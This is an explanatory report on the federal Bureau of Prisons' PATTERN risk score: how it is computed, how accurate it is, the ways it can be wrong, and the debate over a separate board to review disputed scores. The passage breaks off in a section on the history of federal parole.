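# Human review boards as a check on algorithmic risk scores in prisons

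## How a prison risk score decides early release, and how it can be wrong

A risk score is a number, computed from a person's record, that estimates how likely a later event is, usually a new arrest. Many US states use such scores in criminal justice. Since January 2020, the Federal Bureau of Prisons has used a tool called PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs) to sort the people in its custody into four risk categories: minimum, low, medium and high. The category largely determines who may leave prison early. The Bureau runs PATTERN under the First Step Act, which Congress passed in December 2018.

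Prisoners sometimes dispute their scores. One proposal would let them take the dispute to a review board, a panel separate from the staff who produced the score. Whether such a board would help depends partly on how scores can be wrong, which depends on how the Bureau produces them.

The Act requires the Bureau to assess every prisoner's risk of reoffending and the needs that bear on that risk, such as drug treatment or schooling, and to offer programs that address those needs. It also requires the Department of Justice to test the assessment system statistically every year and publish the results. The National Institute of Justice, the department's research agency, developed PATTERN for it in 2019, according to *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

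### From a record to a category

PATTERN has four scales, two for men and two for women. In each pair, one scale estimates general recidivism and the other violent recidivism. General recidivism means any new arrest within three years of release, or any return to federal custody; traffic offenses other than drunk driving do not count. Violent recidivism means a new arrest for a violent act in the same period.

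PATTERN scores men and women on separate scales because their rates of reoffending differ. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) reports that among people who left federal prison in the 2019 fiscal year, 46.8% of men and 31.4% of women had a new arrest or a return to custody within three years. For violent arrests, the figures were 18.9% and 5.5%. A single scale could overstate the danger that women pose. PATTERN's developers also reported that fitting each scale to one sex and one outcome improved its predictions, according to *Tool to predict recidivism in federal inmates could make more prisoners eligible* (2021).

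PATTERN draws on fifteen items in all, though no scale uses every one of them; the longest, the men's general scale, adds up points for fourteen. Age and criminal history dominate. On the men's general scale a man under 26 gets 35 points for his age and a man over 60 gets none, while a long criminal history adds up to 40. Breaking prison rules adds a few points. A high school diploma, drug treatment and completed courses take some away. Here is how the current scoring guide would treat an invented but unremarkable case, a man of 34 serving time for a nonviolent offense:

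| Fact in the record | General scale | Violent scale |
|---|---|---|
| Age 34 | 21 | 12 |
| Five criminal history points | 16 | 6 |
| One minor act of violence, over ten years ago | 1 | 2 |
| High school diploma | −2 | −2 |
| Drug treatment needed, none completed | 0 | 0 |
| One minor incident report in prison | 1 | 1 |
| Eight months since that report | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 38 | 20 |

His other items add nothing. The totals are then compared with cut-points, the scores that separate the risk categories. On the men's general scale, a score of 5 or less is minimum risk, 6 to 39 is low, 40 to 54 is medium, and 55 or more is high. On the men's violent scale, 8 to 24 is low. He is therefore low risk on both scales, though only two points short of medium on the general scale.

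When the two scales disagree, the higher category becomes the final one. Every violent arrest is also an arrest, but the violent scale still adds information because the same category represents very different probabilities on the two scales. Of the men at medium risk on the general scale, 58.9% had a new arrest or returned to custody, while 21.1% of those at medium risk on the violent scale had a new violent arrest. A man can therefore be fairly unlikely to be arrested or returned to custody for any reason and still belong to a group with a one-in-five chance of a new violent arrest. Under this rule, nobody is rated low risk on the basis of one scale alone. The rule counts against a minority of men: the National Institute of Justice found that 7.0% were in the medium or high range only because of the general scale, and another 4.5% only because of the violent scale.

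A prisoner's risk category can change at each reassessment, which Bureau policy calls for every 180 days, and every 90 days in the last year before release. Staff calculated reassessments by hand until August 2021, GAO reports. Now they press a button, and software takes the data from SENTRY, the Bureau's database of prisoners. Scores tend to fall over time. Among men with at least two assessments, the general score fell by an average of 7.5 points between the first and the last, and about a third of that drop came from aging alone.

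### What the category opens and what it closes

A prisoner's risk score affects how many time credits they can earn. Under the federal regulation *First Step Act Time Credits* (eCFR, 2022), an eligible prisoner earns ten days of credit for every thirty days of successful participation in recommended programs or activities, or fifteen days if they have stayed at minimum or low risk through their two most recent assessments. Over a year, these rates yield roughly 120 and 180 days. GAO notes that in practice the Bureau awards credits to anyone who keeps an "earning status", so a prisoner on a waiting list for a class still earns them.

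Risk category affects the use of credits more than the earning of them. If a sentence includes supervised release, a period of supervision in the community after imprisonment, up to a year's worth of credits can make it start earlier. Credits beyond that go towards prerelease custody, either in a halfway house or at home. Both uses normally require a minimum or low risk category through the last two assessments. A prisoner at medium or high risk still earns ten days a month but can use them only if a warden approves an individual petition, which the Bureau seldom grants. At the end of 2024, about 25,000 people in federal custody were eligible to earn credits but were rated medium or high risk.

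In WXXI News' *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners* (2022), Jim Felman, a Tampa attorney who follows the Act, said PATTERN divides federal prisoners into those who can get credit and leave early and those who cannot. Strictly, the second group can get the credit but can't use it, so the practical effect is much the same.

However, a low risk category does not guarantee early release. The Act excludes people convicted of certain offenses from earning credits, and a final deportation order prevents a prisoner from applying them. GAO examined 29,934 people who could have moved to prerelease custody between the end of March and the end of December 2024. For about 71% of them, the Bureau had not applied all the credits they were due, which staff blamed mainly on a shortage of halfway-house places. A prisoner who gets a score corrected may therefore still have to wait for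 a place.

Under an interim rule effective 30 September 2026, prisoners start earning credits when their prison term starts, including while they wait for transport to their assigned prison, according to National Herald's *US expands prison time credits, opening door to earlier release for thousands*. The Bureau expects the change to give each affected prisoner nearly 24 more days on average. The rule does not change the role of the risk category.

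### The version in use and its accuracy

The Department of Justice published a first draft of PATTERN in July 2019, and the Bureau of Prisons began scoring people with version 1.2 in January 2020. Reviewers then found typing errors in the scoring sheets and deeper faults in the data behind the points. A revised edition corrected only the typing errors. For version 1.3, the institute's consultants recalculated the weights from corrected data. That version was formally approved in April 2022 and went into use the next month. The Bureau's *PATTERN Risk Assessment* page lists it as current, and GAO still described it as the most recent version in January 2026.

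GAO also counted the August 2024 study as the latest revalidation, meaning a statistical test of whether the tool still predicts as claimed. For the study, Rhys Hester of Clemson University and Ryan Labrecque of the research institute RTI International used Bureau files to compute version 1.3 scores for 40,293 people who left federal prison in the 2019 fiscal year. They then checked who had a new arrest or a return to custody within three years. The rate rose steeply with the risk category. On the men's general scale, it was 9.6% for the minimum group, 31.4% for the low group, 58.9% for the medium group and 77.5% for the high group. For women, the rates were 7.4%, 33.7%, 55.8% and 69.7%.

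The usual summary of such results is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen person who had a new arrest had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. PATTERN's four scales scored between 0.745 and 0.776 at three years, using each person's last assessment before release. The institute calls these values strong. They also mean that the scales put more than one in five such pairs in the wrong order.

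These figures have two limits that matter to anyone contesting a score. An AUC measures only how well the scores rank people, so adding ten points to everyone's score would leave it unchanged, even though many people would cross a cut-point and lose the use of their credits. The study was also retrospective. Everyone in it left prison before the Bureau began using PATTERN, and researchers calculated their scores afterwards. The figures therefore measure how well the formula works on Bureau records, not how often staff apply it correctly.

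Outcomes for people with the same score also differ persistently by race. On the general scale, Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely than white men with the same score to have a new arrest or return to custody, Hispanic men were 4.3 points less likely, and Native American men were 12.5 points more likely. Black women were 7.9 points less likely than white women. On the violent scale, the difference reverses for Black men, who were 4.9 points more likely than white men with the same score to be arrested for a violent offense. The institute calls the disparity its leading concern about PATTERN and has not found a remedy.

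### Four ways a score can be wrong

"Wrong" covers several different faults, and a reviewer would have to look in a different place for each.

An input error is a wrong fact in the record the software uses to compute the score. Suppose a clerk dates our 34-year-old's incident report six months too late, so that it appears to be two months old. The item for time since the last incident then adds three points instead of one. His general score rises from 38 to 40, which puts him at medium risk. His violent score rises to 22, which is still low, but the higher of the two categories determines his risk level. He therefore cannot use his credits until somebody corrects the date or enough time passes that the error no longer affects his category.

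It is hard to judge how common such mistakes are. GAO found plenty of bad data in SENTRY, including 97 programs and activities that each appeared to have a single participant, probably because staff at a former prison had forgotten to close an entry. Yet PATTERN awards points for completing courses, and GAO found the data on completions generally accurate, so much of the bad data would not affect scores. But one case file recorded that a prisoner completed a program on the day he or she came off the waiting list, though the program generally lasts six to nine months.

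A scoring error assigns the wrong points or risk category to correct facts. Hamilton (2022) told a House subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Melissa Hamilton* that the early scoring sheets had wrong point values on three of the four scales and wrong cut-points on the other. Automation has removed addition errors, but it can't determine how a fact should be counted. When the developers built PATTERN, they counted a prisoner on the waiting list for a high school equivalency class as not participating. The Bureau counts such a prisoner as enrolled, which takes one point off a man's general score and three off a woman's. This discrepancy favors prisoners, so they have no reason to complain about it.

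A model error is a fault in the tool itself, such as wrong weights or a badly chosen outcome, that affects everyone it scores. The score would be wrong even if a clerk copied every fact and followed the scoring sheet correctly. Hamilton, a professor of law and criminal justice at the University of Surrey, described several such faults in version 1.2. For instance, the developers had counted the programs that people took part in when they meant to count the programs that people finished. By her account, the faults made 37 of 60 possible item weights incorrect and put about 14,000 people in the wrong category.

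The choice of which outcome to predict is harder to classify. PATTERN's general scale predicts arrests and returns to custody, and arrests depend on where police patrol as well as on what people do. If police patrol patterns explain part of the racial disparity, then the choice of outcome is a model error. The Bureau has been working with the University of California, Berkeley, since 2023 to see whether it could use reconvictions instead of rearrests, but GAO reported in January 2026 that it was too early to know whether the data would be usable.

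Omitted information is a fact relevant to one person's risk that the tool does not take into account. None of the fifteen items records physical health, so if a man at medium risk has a stroke and can no longer walk, the stroke does not change his score. More often, the omitted fact is a course the prisoner has completed. The Bureau's August 2025 guide lists 48 programs meant to reduce reoffending and 73 other activities, but GAO found that only ten of the programs and one of the activities lower a score when completed. A prisoner may finish several of the others, and change a good deal in the process, without any effect on the score. In such cases the record, the arithmetic and the weights may all be sound. The objection is that the score describes people with a similar record, and this person differs from them in a way that affects risk.

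### Why a false positive proves little by itself

A false positive is a person classed as higher risk who has no new arrest. False positives are common, though each one is not necessarily a mistake. In the 2024 revalidation, 29% of the men who had no new arrest for three years had been classed as medium or high risk on the general scale. On the violent scale the figure was 38%, and about two-thirds of the men it classed as medium or high risk had no violent arrest.

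A risk score estimates a probability. If a hundred men have correct records and a correctly computed 60% chance of a new arrest, and the estimate is right, about forty of them will not be arrested again. Those forty are false positives, but nobody made an error in scoring them, just as a forecaster who gives a 60% chance of rain has not made an error when the day stays dry. A reviewer who read their files beforehand would find nothing to correct, unless some fact the score left out set one man apart from the rest.

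A wrong score can also appear correct after release. If the man with the misdated incident report leaves prison and police arrest him a year later, his score counts as a correct prediction, even though his category was wrong on the day it was assigned. Because what happens after release can't settle whether a particular score was right, someone has to check the record, the points or the relevance of what the tool left out. Outcomes are informative across many people. If only 40 in 100 people with an estimated 60% chance of a new arrest were arrested, year after year, the weights would be at fault, and a revalidation would be the way to find out.

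The number of false positives also depends on where officials set the cut-points, which is a policy choice. Hamilton argued in 2022 that PATTERN was designed to favor false positives over false negatives (people classed as lower risk who do have a new arrest), and that the science did not require this. Three months later, the Attorney General changed the cut-points on both general scales. In the 2024 figures, her description still fits the men's violent scale, which wrongly flagged 38% of those without a violent arrest and missed 22% of those with one. The two error rates on the men's general scale are now about equal, at 29% and 30%. The women's general scale errs much more in the other direction. It wrongly flagged 11% of the women who had no new arrest or return to custody, and missed 64% of those who had either.

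## The case for a separate review board, and what it would examine

In October 2019, three months before the Bureau of Prisons began scoring people with PATTERN, a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on the First Step Act. In her prepared statement, the witness Melissa Hamilton, a law professor and former police and corrections officer, called for a stand-alone way for prisoners to dispute their risk scores. The Justice Department seemed to be planning to send such disputes through the prisons' internal grievance system, which she judged "insufficient and inapplicable".

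*Reprogramming Recidivism* (Cyphert, 2020), a law review article on PATTERN, quotes the four-sentence passage in which Hamilton says that algorithmic risk assessment needs its own procedures for challenge. The passage does not specify who would hear a challenge, what they would look at or what they could change.

In her spoken testimony, printed in the House Judiciary Committee's *First Step Act* (2021), Hamilton told members that secrecy often undermines risk tools because the people affected do not trust them. She also calculated that the first draft of PATTERN had false positive rates of 32% for general recidivism and 46% for violent recidivism. Yet she thought the tool had some merit, and she was asking for a check on it while it stayed in use. In 2022 she acknowledged that building such a tool for a large national population is very difficult.

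She returned to the subject in September 2022, when the department invited comments on PATTERN. In her contribution to the National Institute of Justice's *Stakeholder Statements Submitted in Response to the Department of Justice’s Continued Review* (2022), she asked for a process that would give people their scored PATTERN documents and a right to challenge errors. Validation studies had by then found scoring errors affecting thousands of prisoners. She added that a large body of research shows that prisoners respond to fair procedures. That argument concerns whether people accept decisions about them, so it could hold even if a board rarely changed a score, but it gives no reason to expect that a board would find the errors.

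Hamilton's 2022 statement doesn't specify who would decide a challenge either. A "risk assessment review task force" is one possibility, but that name doesn't define the group's duties. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) had a Task Force on Risk Assessment Tools, which had a different job. According to NACDL's *A Long and Winding Road to an Invaluable New Resource*, its members concluded that a guide for defense lawyers would be the most useful thing to produce, and they commissioned Hamilton to write it.

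### What a prisoner can do without a board

Cyphert concluded in 2020 that a prisoner with a medium or high score appeared able to challenge it only by petitioning the warden. Under the Act, the warden may approve the petition after finding that the prisoner would not be a danger to society, has made a good-faith effort to lower their risk through programs, and is unlikely to reoffend.

Cyphert gave several reasons why a warden might refuse. A risk score that looks objective can anchor the warden's judgment. The warden may also fear bad publicity if a released prisoner commits a new crime. And wardens have their own biases, which a standard tool is supposed to keep out of the decision.

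The petition is also poorly suited to a prisoner whose record contains an error. In the earlier example, a clerk dated a man's incident report six months too late. He needs someone to correct the date, but the petition requires him to show that he is safe to release despite a medium score. Even if the warden grants it, the wrong date stays in the record, and the warden may refuse it without anyone having checked the date.

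Public comment does not replace a review of individual scores. The National Institute of Justice received nearly 175 comments on the first draft of PATTERN during a 45-day comment period in 2019. Commenters could object to the tool's design but had no way to get a ruling on anyone's score.

Some prisoners have gone to court instead. In *Delorenzo v. Nunley* (Western District of Virginia, 2025), a prisoner argued that defects in PATTERN prevented him from reaching a low score. The respondent asked the court to dismiss the case as premature, partly because Delorenzo did not have a low or minimum risk category and could not get one. The court called this argument fallacious, since he was challenging the tool for keeping him out of those categories. The case shows how the government can use a disputed score to argue that a court should not hear the challenge to it. A review board would not necessarily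 have helped Delorenzo, because his complaint was about the tool rather than his record.

Supporters of a board can also point to PATTERN's history. Marissa Gerchick and Brandon Buskey of the American Civil Liberties Union, writing in the same 2022 collection as Hamilton, said that repeated errors in both the software and the human work around it had misclassified tens of thousands of people, and stressed that these were only the known errors. Hamilton warned that automation could make mistakes systematic. Software that reads the wrong field makes the same mistake on every file, while a clerk who adds up points by hand may slip on only one. However, she used this to argue for regular audits, in addition to a right of challenge.

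An error in a risk score can become more serious after the Bureau has assigned the score, which is a reason to correct errors even when they make no difference at the time. Under the First Step Act, prisoners at minimum and low risk have the same access to time credits, so an error between those two categories had seemed harmless. But on 26 March 2020, within three months of the first scores, Attorney General William Barr issued a memorandum telling the Bureau not to give prisoners above minimum risk priority for home confinement during the COVID-19 pandemic. The same error could then keep someone in prison during the pandemic.

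### What the law offers

The best-known American ruling on challenges to risk scores is *State v. Loomis* (2016). A Wisconsin judge had considered a score from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, when sentencing Eric Loomis, who objected that the company kept its formula secret. According to Criminal Legal News, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that using COMPAS did not violate his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, but it recommended standards for future use.

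Parts of the court's reasoning nevertheless support the case for a board. The court observed that Loomis had seen his COMPAS report and could check the answers and public records behind it. A federal prisoner cannot do the same without the scored documents that Hamilton requested. The court also insisted that a score must not determine a sentence and that a judge needs other grounds for it. But PATTERN's risk category does determine whether an otherwise eligible prisoner can use time credits, unless a warden intervenes.

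*Loomis* can support a board only by analogy, though, because it is a state ruling about sentencing, where the defendant has a lawyer and a hearing. The US Supreme Court has long held that prisoners have no inherent constitutional right to release before their sentence ends, so a federal prisoner would have to show that the First Step Act itself creates a right that due process protects.

A case about schoolteachers deals more directly with errors. Houston's school district rated teachers partly with software that estimated how much each had raised pupils' test scores, and it used the ratings to help decide whom to fire. The vendor treated the software as a trade secret, so teachers could not recalculate their own scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court let the teachers' procedural due process claim proceed. It reasoned that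 teachers with no meaningful way to check their scores could lose their jobs by mistake. The district later settled.

Unlike with the Houston system, anyone with the right facts can recompute a PATTERN score by hand, because the Bureau publishes the points and cut-points. The secrecy objection therefore applies mainly to the facts the Bureau holds about a person and to the data behind the tool, which the Justice Department declined to release in full. Correcting a PATTERN score is also much easier. Houston's district had said that changing one teacher's information would mean rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which might alter everyone else's scores. PATTERN adds up points, so correcting one prisoner's record doesn't change anyone else's score. The Houston case is thus a stronger argument for letting prisoners check how the Bureau applied PATTERN's formula than for attacking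 the formula itself.

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that a fair challenge requires government computer systems to keep audit trails, so that a person can learn which facts and rules produced a decision. She also wanted agencies to warn hearing officers that automated systems make mistakes, and to make the officers explain in detail any reliance on a computer's output. Her proposals address automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output and overlook signs that it is wrong. A review board would add little if its members trusted the score as much as everyone else did.

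The European Union's data protection law gives people a right to contest certain decisions that computers make without human involvement, but it leaves much of the procedure open. *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), by Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, compares ways to specify that procedure, from detailed rules about deadlines and evidence to broad standards that leave the design to whoever runs the system. Hamilton's call for a stand-alone mechanism is at the broad end. If Congress enacted it in those words, the Bureau could comply just by providing a form and an address to send it to.

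### Checking the record

Hamilton asked for the scored documents and a right to challenge errors in them. Whoever heard the challenge would need an order in which to check things, and the way PATTERN produces a score suggests one. Hamilton did not propose the steps that are more detailed than her request, which are inferred from that process.

A reviewer would first check where each fact came from. PATTERN's software reads SENTRY, which holds only what staff have entered. Cyphert thought the presentence report was the most likely source for facts about a prisoner's life before prison. A federal probation officer prepares this report for the judge after a defendant pleads guilty or is found guilty. It describes the defendant's criminal record, family, education, work and health.

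A mistake in the presentence report is hard to undo. Cyphert explains that the sentencing court has no jurisdiction to correct the report after sentencing, even if the prisoner later finds a mistake. The prisoner may not know about the mistake, because the court can withhold parts of the report from the defendant and the defense lawyer. The report can also include hearsay, such as a third party's account of what someone else said. The judge only needs to find that a fact is more likely true than not.

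Defendants can object to the report before sentencing, but they have little reason to contest details that won't affect the sentence. Suppose the report lists another person's fifteen-year-old conviction for a scuffle. If it won't change the sentence, the defense lawyer may not object. Years later, that conviction adds one point to the man's general score and two to his violent score.

A review board could not rewrite the presentence report, but with the right authority it could decide which facts the Bureau uses to compute a score. Some mistakes would be easier to correct than others. If the report dates an offense to 2008 and SENTRY dates it to 2018, the board only has to compare the two. If a state court has since overturned a conviction, a certified copy of the order should be enough. The board would have more difficulty if staff classed an old assault as serious because of one witness's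 account in the report, since it would be reopening a factual question long after the event, probably without the witness. It might reasonably refuse unless the prisoner produced a document that contradicted the account.

The disciplinary record raises a similar problem. Hamilton told the National Institute of Justice that prison discipline requires little due process and that practices vary widely between prisons. Some write up the most trivial acts, while others keep order by different means, so a prisoner's score can depend on where the Bureau sends him. On the men's scales, a single minor incident report adds one point, plus up to three more if it is recent.

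A board could limit itself to checking the records, to see whether a disciplinary officer later threw the report out, whether its date is right and whether it belongs to this prisoner. Or it could ask whether the prisoner did what the report alleges, which would make it a second court of appeal for prison discipline. Even this broader review would not address Hamilton's complaint about uneven enforcement. A man in a strict prison may have an accurate report of a petty offense in his file, and a board could see the unfairness only by comparing his prison with others.

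For complaints about programs, the board would have to ask whether the prisoner finished the course and whether finishing it lowers the score. Many complaints would probably fail on the second question, since few of the Bureau's programs count towards PATTERN. A prisoner may be right that a certificate is missing from the record and still have the same score after it is added.

### Checking the points and the category

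Once the facts are right, the reviewer can recompute the score, but this requires knowing what each item means as well as how many points it carries. Hamilton noted that the Bureau had not always scored PATTERN using the definitions its developers intended, and the rule on waiting lists for high school equivalency classes is an example. A consultants' review of version 1.2, from the Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs, has appendices on how the tool defines its variables, on corrected points and on corrected score ranges for each category. A board would need equivalent documents for every version.

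The version matters because a prisoner may dispute an old assessment. Someone the Bureau scored in 2021 has a version 1.2 score, and applying today's points would not show whether that score was correct. A reviewer would therefore check which version applied on the day of the assessment, and then whether staff or software used that version's points and cut-points. Prisoners could not easily do this from the department's early explanations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The First Step Act of 2018* (2020), which introduced version 1.2, gave scoring examples that used the general risk score, but the final category also depends on the violent score.

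A board could find that the Bureau applied the wrong cut-point, but it is much less clear whether it could find that a cut-point was set in the wrong place. According to Cyphert, the department lowered the cut-points in January 2020 without any meaningful explanation, which made it harder to qualify as low risk. Hamilton pointed out that her field has no agreed standard for what "low" or "medium" means, so policymakers could raise the cut-points without violating any scientific principle. But for the same reason, a board would have no scientific ground for moving a cut-point for one prisoner, and everyone else with the same score would have an equal claim to the change.

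### Facts the tool leaves out

Omitted information is the hardest part of the examination, because the scoring sheet has no line where the board could add it. If the board could consider only the sheet, it would have to uphold the medium score of the man whose stroke left him unable to walk.

Hamilton suggested that the Bureau's assessment system could take account of protective factors, such as self-control, counseling and supportive relationships. This would change the system for everyone. In the meantime, the least disruptive way for a board to deal with such facts in individual cases would be to leave the score alone and attach a written finding to the prisoner's petition to the warden. The board would state that the score was correctly computed but did not reflect the stroke, and describe the medical evidence. The warden would still decide, but one who feared public criticism might find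 it easier to approve the petition if they could point to an outside body's finding.

The board would need a test for which facts deserve this treatment, or nearly every prisoner could claim to be an exception. A sensible test would require documentation, a clear connection to the risk of a new arrest, and some assurance that PATTERN doesn't already count the fact in another form. A man of 55 who argues that he has outgrown crime would usually fail, since the tool already gives him fewer points for his age. The man with the stroke has a better case, but it could still fail because some of the arrests that PATTERN predicts are for offenses that don't require walking.

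A board would also examine whether anyone has tested the tool on people like the prisoner. It could look this up in the National Institute of Justice's yearly revalidations instead of running its own tests, though the results may be awkward to apply. In the figures that Hamilton took from the 2021 revalidation, 31% of white men and 31% of Black men in the low category of the general scale had a new arrest or returned to custody, compared with 52% of Native American men and 21% of Asian men.

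An Asian man could fairly object that his category overstates his risk. But if the board adjusted his score for his race, it would also have to raise the scores of Native American men to be consistent, and any adjustment by race would face serious constitutional objections. The board would do better to record the discrepancy in its reasons and report it to the people who revalidate the tool.

### A worked file

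This example of the scoring arithmetic is hypothetical, but its points come from the current scoring guide. A 34-year-old man is serving time for a nonviolent offense, and his general score is 40, the lowest in the medium category. He asks for a review, complaining that his record includes a minor incident report that a disciplinary officer threw out on appeal. He also complains that it omits the high school equivalency program he completed at his previous prison, where staff never entered his certificate. The board obtains the appeal decision and a copy of the certificate and accepts both complaints.

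| Item | General, as recorded | General, corrected | Violent, as recorded | Violent, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 34 | 21 | 21 | 12 | 12 |
| Five criminal history points | 16 | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| One minor act of violence, over ten years ago | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| High school equivalency | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| One minor incident report in prison | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Eight months since that report | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
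| Total | 40 | 36 | 22 | 18 |
| Category | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

His other items add no points. The incident report counts twice, once for existing and once for being less than a year old, so removing it takes two points off each scale. The certificate takes off another two. His violent score was already low, so his final category becomes low once his general score falls below 40.

Either correction alone would have been enough, since each lowers the general score to 38, and a busy board might stop after the first. But if it removed the incident report and ignored the certificate, and the man later got a genuine minor incident report, his general score eight months after that report would be 40, putting him back at medium risk. If the board had made both corrections, his score would be 38 and he would still be at low risk.

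Suppose a second man has the same two errors in his file but a more violent past. With the incident report counted and the certificate missing, he scores 41 on the general scale and 29 on the violent scale, which is medium on both. (These scores are invented for the example.) The board corrects both errors, which lowers each score by four points, to 37 and 25. He is now low risk on the general scale but still medium on the violent scale, where the low range ends at 24. Because the higher category prevails, his final category is still medium.

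The second man has proved everything he set out to prove, but he still can't use his credits because the violent scale alone now keeps him out of the low category. Hamilton has criticized the rule behind this result because it gives the same final category to men who pose different dangers. She wanted the department to revisit the rule, which a board couldn't do while reviewing one man's case.

It would therefore help a prisoner preparing a challenge to compute both scales before collecting documents. A board could do the same at intake in minutes, then give priority to cases where a correction would change the prisoner's category. It shouldn't turn away all the others, because the corrected points may matter at the next reassessment.

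### Making a correction count

Correcting the current score would not always repair the harm, because earning credits at the higher rate and using them both normally depend on the two most recent assessments. If the first man's wrong medium category stays in his history, he cannot earn at the higher rate until he has two later assessments at low risk.

A man who would otherwise have earned the higher rate throughout could lose about 60 days of credit because of one wrong category. The difference between the two rates comes to 30 days over the 180 days between assessments, and the error lowers his rate for both the period that follows it and the next one. To undo this, a board would need the power to replace the old assessment, and the Bureau would have to recalculate his credits from the date of that assessment.

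The board would not work if the Bureau could ignore all of its findings. A binding decision makes more sense when the board finds a wrong date or a missing certificate, because there is little to weigh. Advice alone might still be useful for judgments about omitted facts, where a warden has the final word anyway.

### Members, evidence and records

The First Step Act already provided for outside experts to advise on PATTERN, the risk assessment tool, but prisoners could not take their own scores to them. John Walters of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the House Judiciary Committee in 2019 that he was one of six members of an Independent Review Committee advising the Justice Department on the tool. The review committee examined possible bias and suggested changes, and the consultants who built PATTERN had run over 200 hours of analysis at its direction.

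A review board would need less statistical expertise than that committee but more knowledge of the Bureau's records. At least one member should know how the Bureau creates and stores them, and another should be able to apply the scoring guide without help from the staff who produced the score. Cyphert's worry about wardens suggests that board members should not report to one. A member from outside the Bureau could also more easily question its practices, such as counting people on a waiting list as enrolled.

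The prisoner would need to see the points for every item, the facts behind them and the guide in force at the time. Confidential passages in a presentence report are an obstacle, because the prisoner can't rebut a statement without reading it. The board could read the passage itself and tell the prisoner which item it affected and roughly what it said. The prisoner would then have less chance to respond than Loomis had, but more than if the board disclosed nothing.

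The sources behind the proposal do not set a standard of proof. The obvious choice is the standard judges use for disputed facts at sentencing, which is whether the fact is more likely true than not. A stricter standard would let the Bureau rely on a doubtful fact simply because it was already in the file. The prisoner could reasonably be required to name the disputed item, and the Bureau to produce the document behind it, because the Bureau has the records. If the Bureau had no document, it could not count the points for that item. Disputes about arithmetic need no standard of proof, since the total is either right or wrong.

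Supporters would have to decide whether a review could raise a score. Some errors favor the prisoner, and a board that corrected only the errors that hurt prisoners would push scores downwards. But prisoners who feared a higher score might not report a mistake. One compromise would be to limit each review to the items the prisoner disputes. If the board found an error that favored many prisoners, it would report it as a fault in the system, without penalizing the person who asked for the review.

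The board's written reasons could be brief. They would state what the board found for each disputed item, which document it relied on, and both totals before and after the review. If the board accepted the Bureau's record, the reasons should also explain why, just as Citron wanted hearing officers to explain their reliance on a computer.

Finally, the board should keep a log that auditors could search by item, prison and cause of error. Hamilton wanted regular audits and checks on which databases the Bureau uses, and auditors could use the log to decide where to start. If a dozen men from the same prison prove that their equivalency certificates are missing, the Bureau should search that prison's records for other cases instead of waiting for each man to complain.

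## The case for existing channels and rare exceptions

Opponents of a review board can accept that PATTERN is sometimes wrong and still argue that people who override a formula usually make its predictions worse. They can also argue that the few overrides worth making are obvious enough for a warden or an ordinary complaint procedure to handle. On this view, a board would mainly add cost, delay and second-guessing.

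### Formulas and the broken leg

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of making predictions about a person. A trained professional can read the file, perhaps hold an interview, and reach a judgment, or a clerk can enter a fixed set of facts into a formula. Meehl gathered about twenty studies in which both methods had predicted the same outcomes, including success on parole. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the professional.

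Later reviews mostly had similar results. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than human judges on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the formula was clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the human judge in only 6% to 16%, so the two were often about equally accurate. In those cases, the argument for using a formula is that it costs less and treats similar people alike.

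The usual explanation is that a formula gives each fact the same weight every time. Someone reading two similar files a week apart may weigh the same facts differently, and a vivid account of an old assault can distract from a duller but more predictive fact, such as age.

The evidence on criminal justice is less consistent. Cyphert's article on PATTERN reports some evidence that risk tools outperform the "unaided clinical judgment" of trained professionals. But Krent and Rucker (2022), in the law review article *The First Step Act*, cite a Dartmouth College study that found COMPAS no better at predicting reoffending than volunteers with no expertise. Stimson (2020), in *The First Step Act's Risk and Needs Assessment Program*, repeats the Justice Department's finding that the first version of PATTERN was 15% more predictive than the average of other American tools. That finding compares PATTERN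 only with other formulas, so it doesn't show how PATTERN would do against a warden or a board reading the same files.

Meehl accepted that people should sometimes ignore a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the movies tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would drop the prediction. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are rare in the data behind it. Overriding it is safe here because the broken leg is easy to verify and its effect is so large that nobody has to weigh it against anything else.

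The PATTERN figures show roughly how decisive such a fact would have to be. In the 2024 revalidation, men in the medium category of the general scale were rearrested or returned to custody nearly twice as often as men in the low category. A fact would therefore have to cut a typical medium-risk man's chance of rearrest or return to custody almost in half to justify treating him as a typical low-risk man. A much weaker fact would be enough for a man one point over the cut-point. But weak facts are common, and people are bad at weighing many of them together.

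Krent and Rucker point to facts that PATTERN leaves out, such as a marriage after the offense, a severe illness, an improvement in the family's finances, and an operation that reduces a sex offender's sex drive. Only some of these are broken legs by Meehl's standard. An illness that leaves someone bedridden could qualify. Marriage is common and at best makes reoffending somewhat less likely, so if it matters, it would be better to collect data on it and add it to the tool. Krent and Rucker note that the algorithm could include such factors over time.

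These arguments don't justify leaving a wrong fact in the record. If a clerk misdates an incident report, correcting the date is not an exception to the formula, because the formula depends on accurate facts. Someone can therefore consistently want very few exceptions and many corrections. Such a person disagrees with supporters of a board most sharply over omitted information, and mostly over who should make the correction when an input is wrong.

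### What exceptions do to consistency

The federal government has tried basing release decisions on individual judgment. As Krent and Rucker recount, a 1910 law gave each federal penitentiary its own parole board, which could release a prisoner if it saw a "reasonable probability" that he would obey the law. Congress created a single national board in 1930. Critics still complained that parole officials had too much discretion and that nobody knew whether they could predict who would reoffend. In 1984 Congress abolished parole for newly sentenced federal prisoners.

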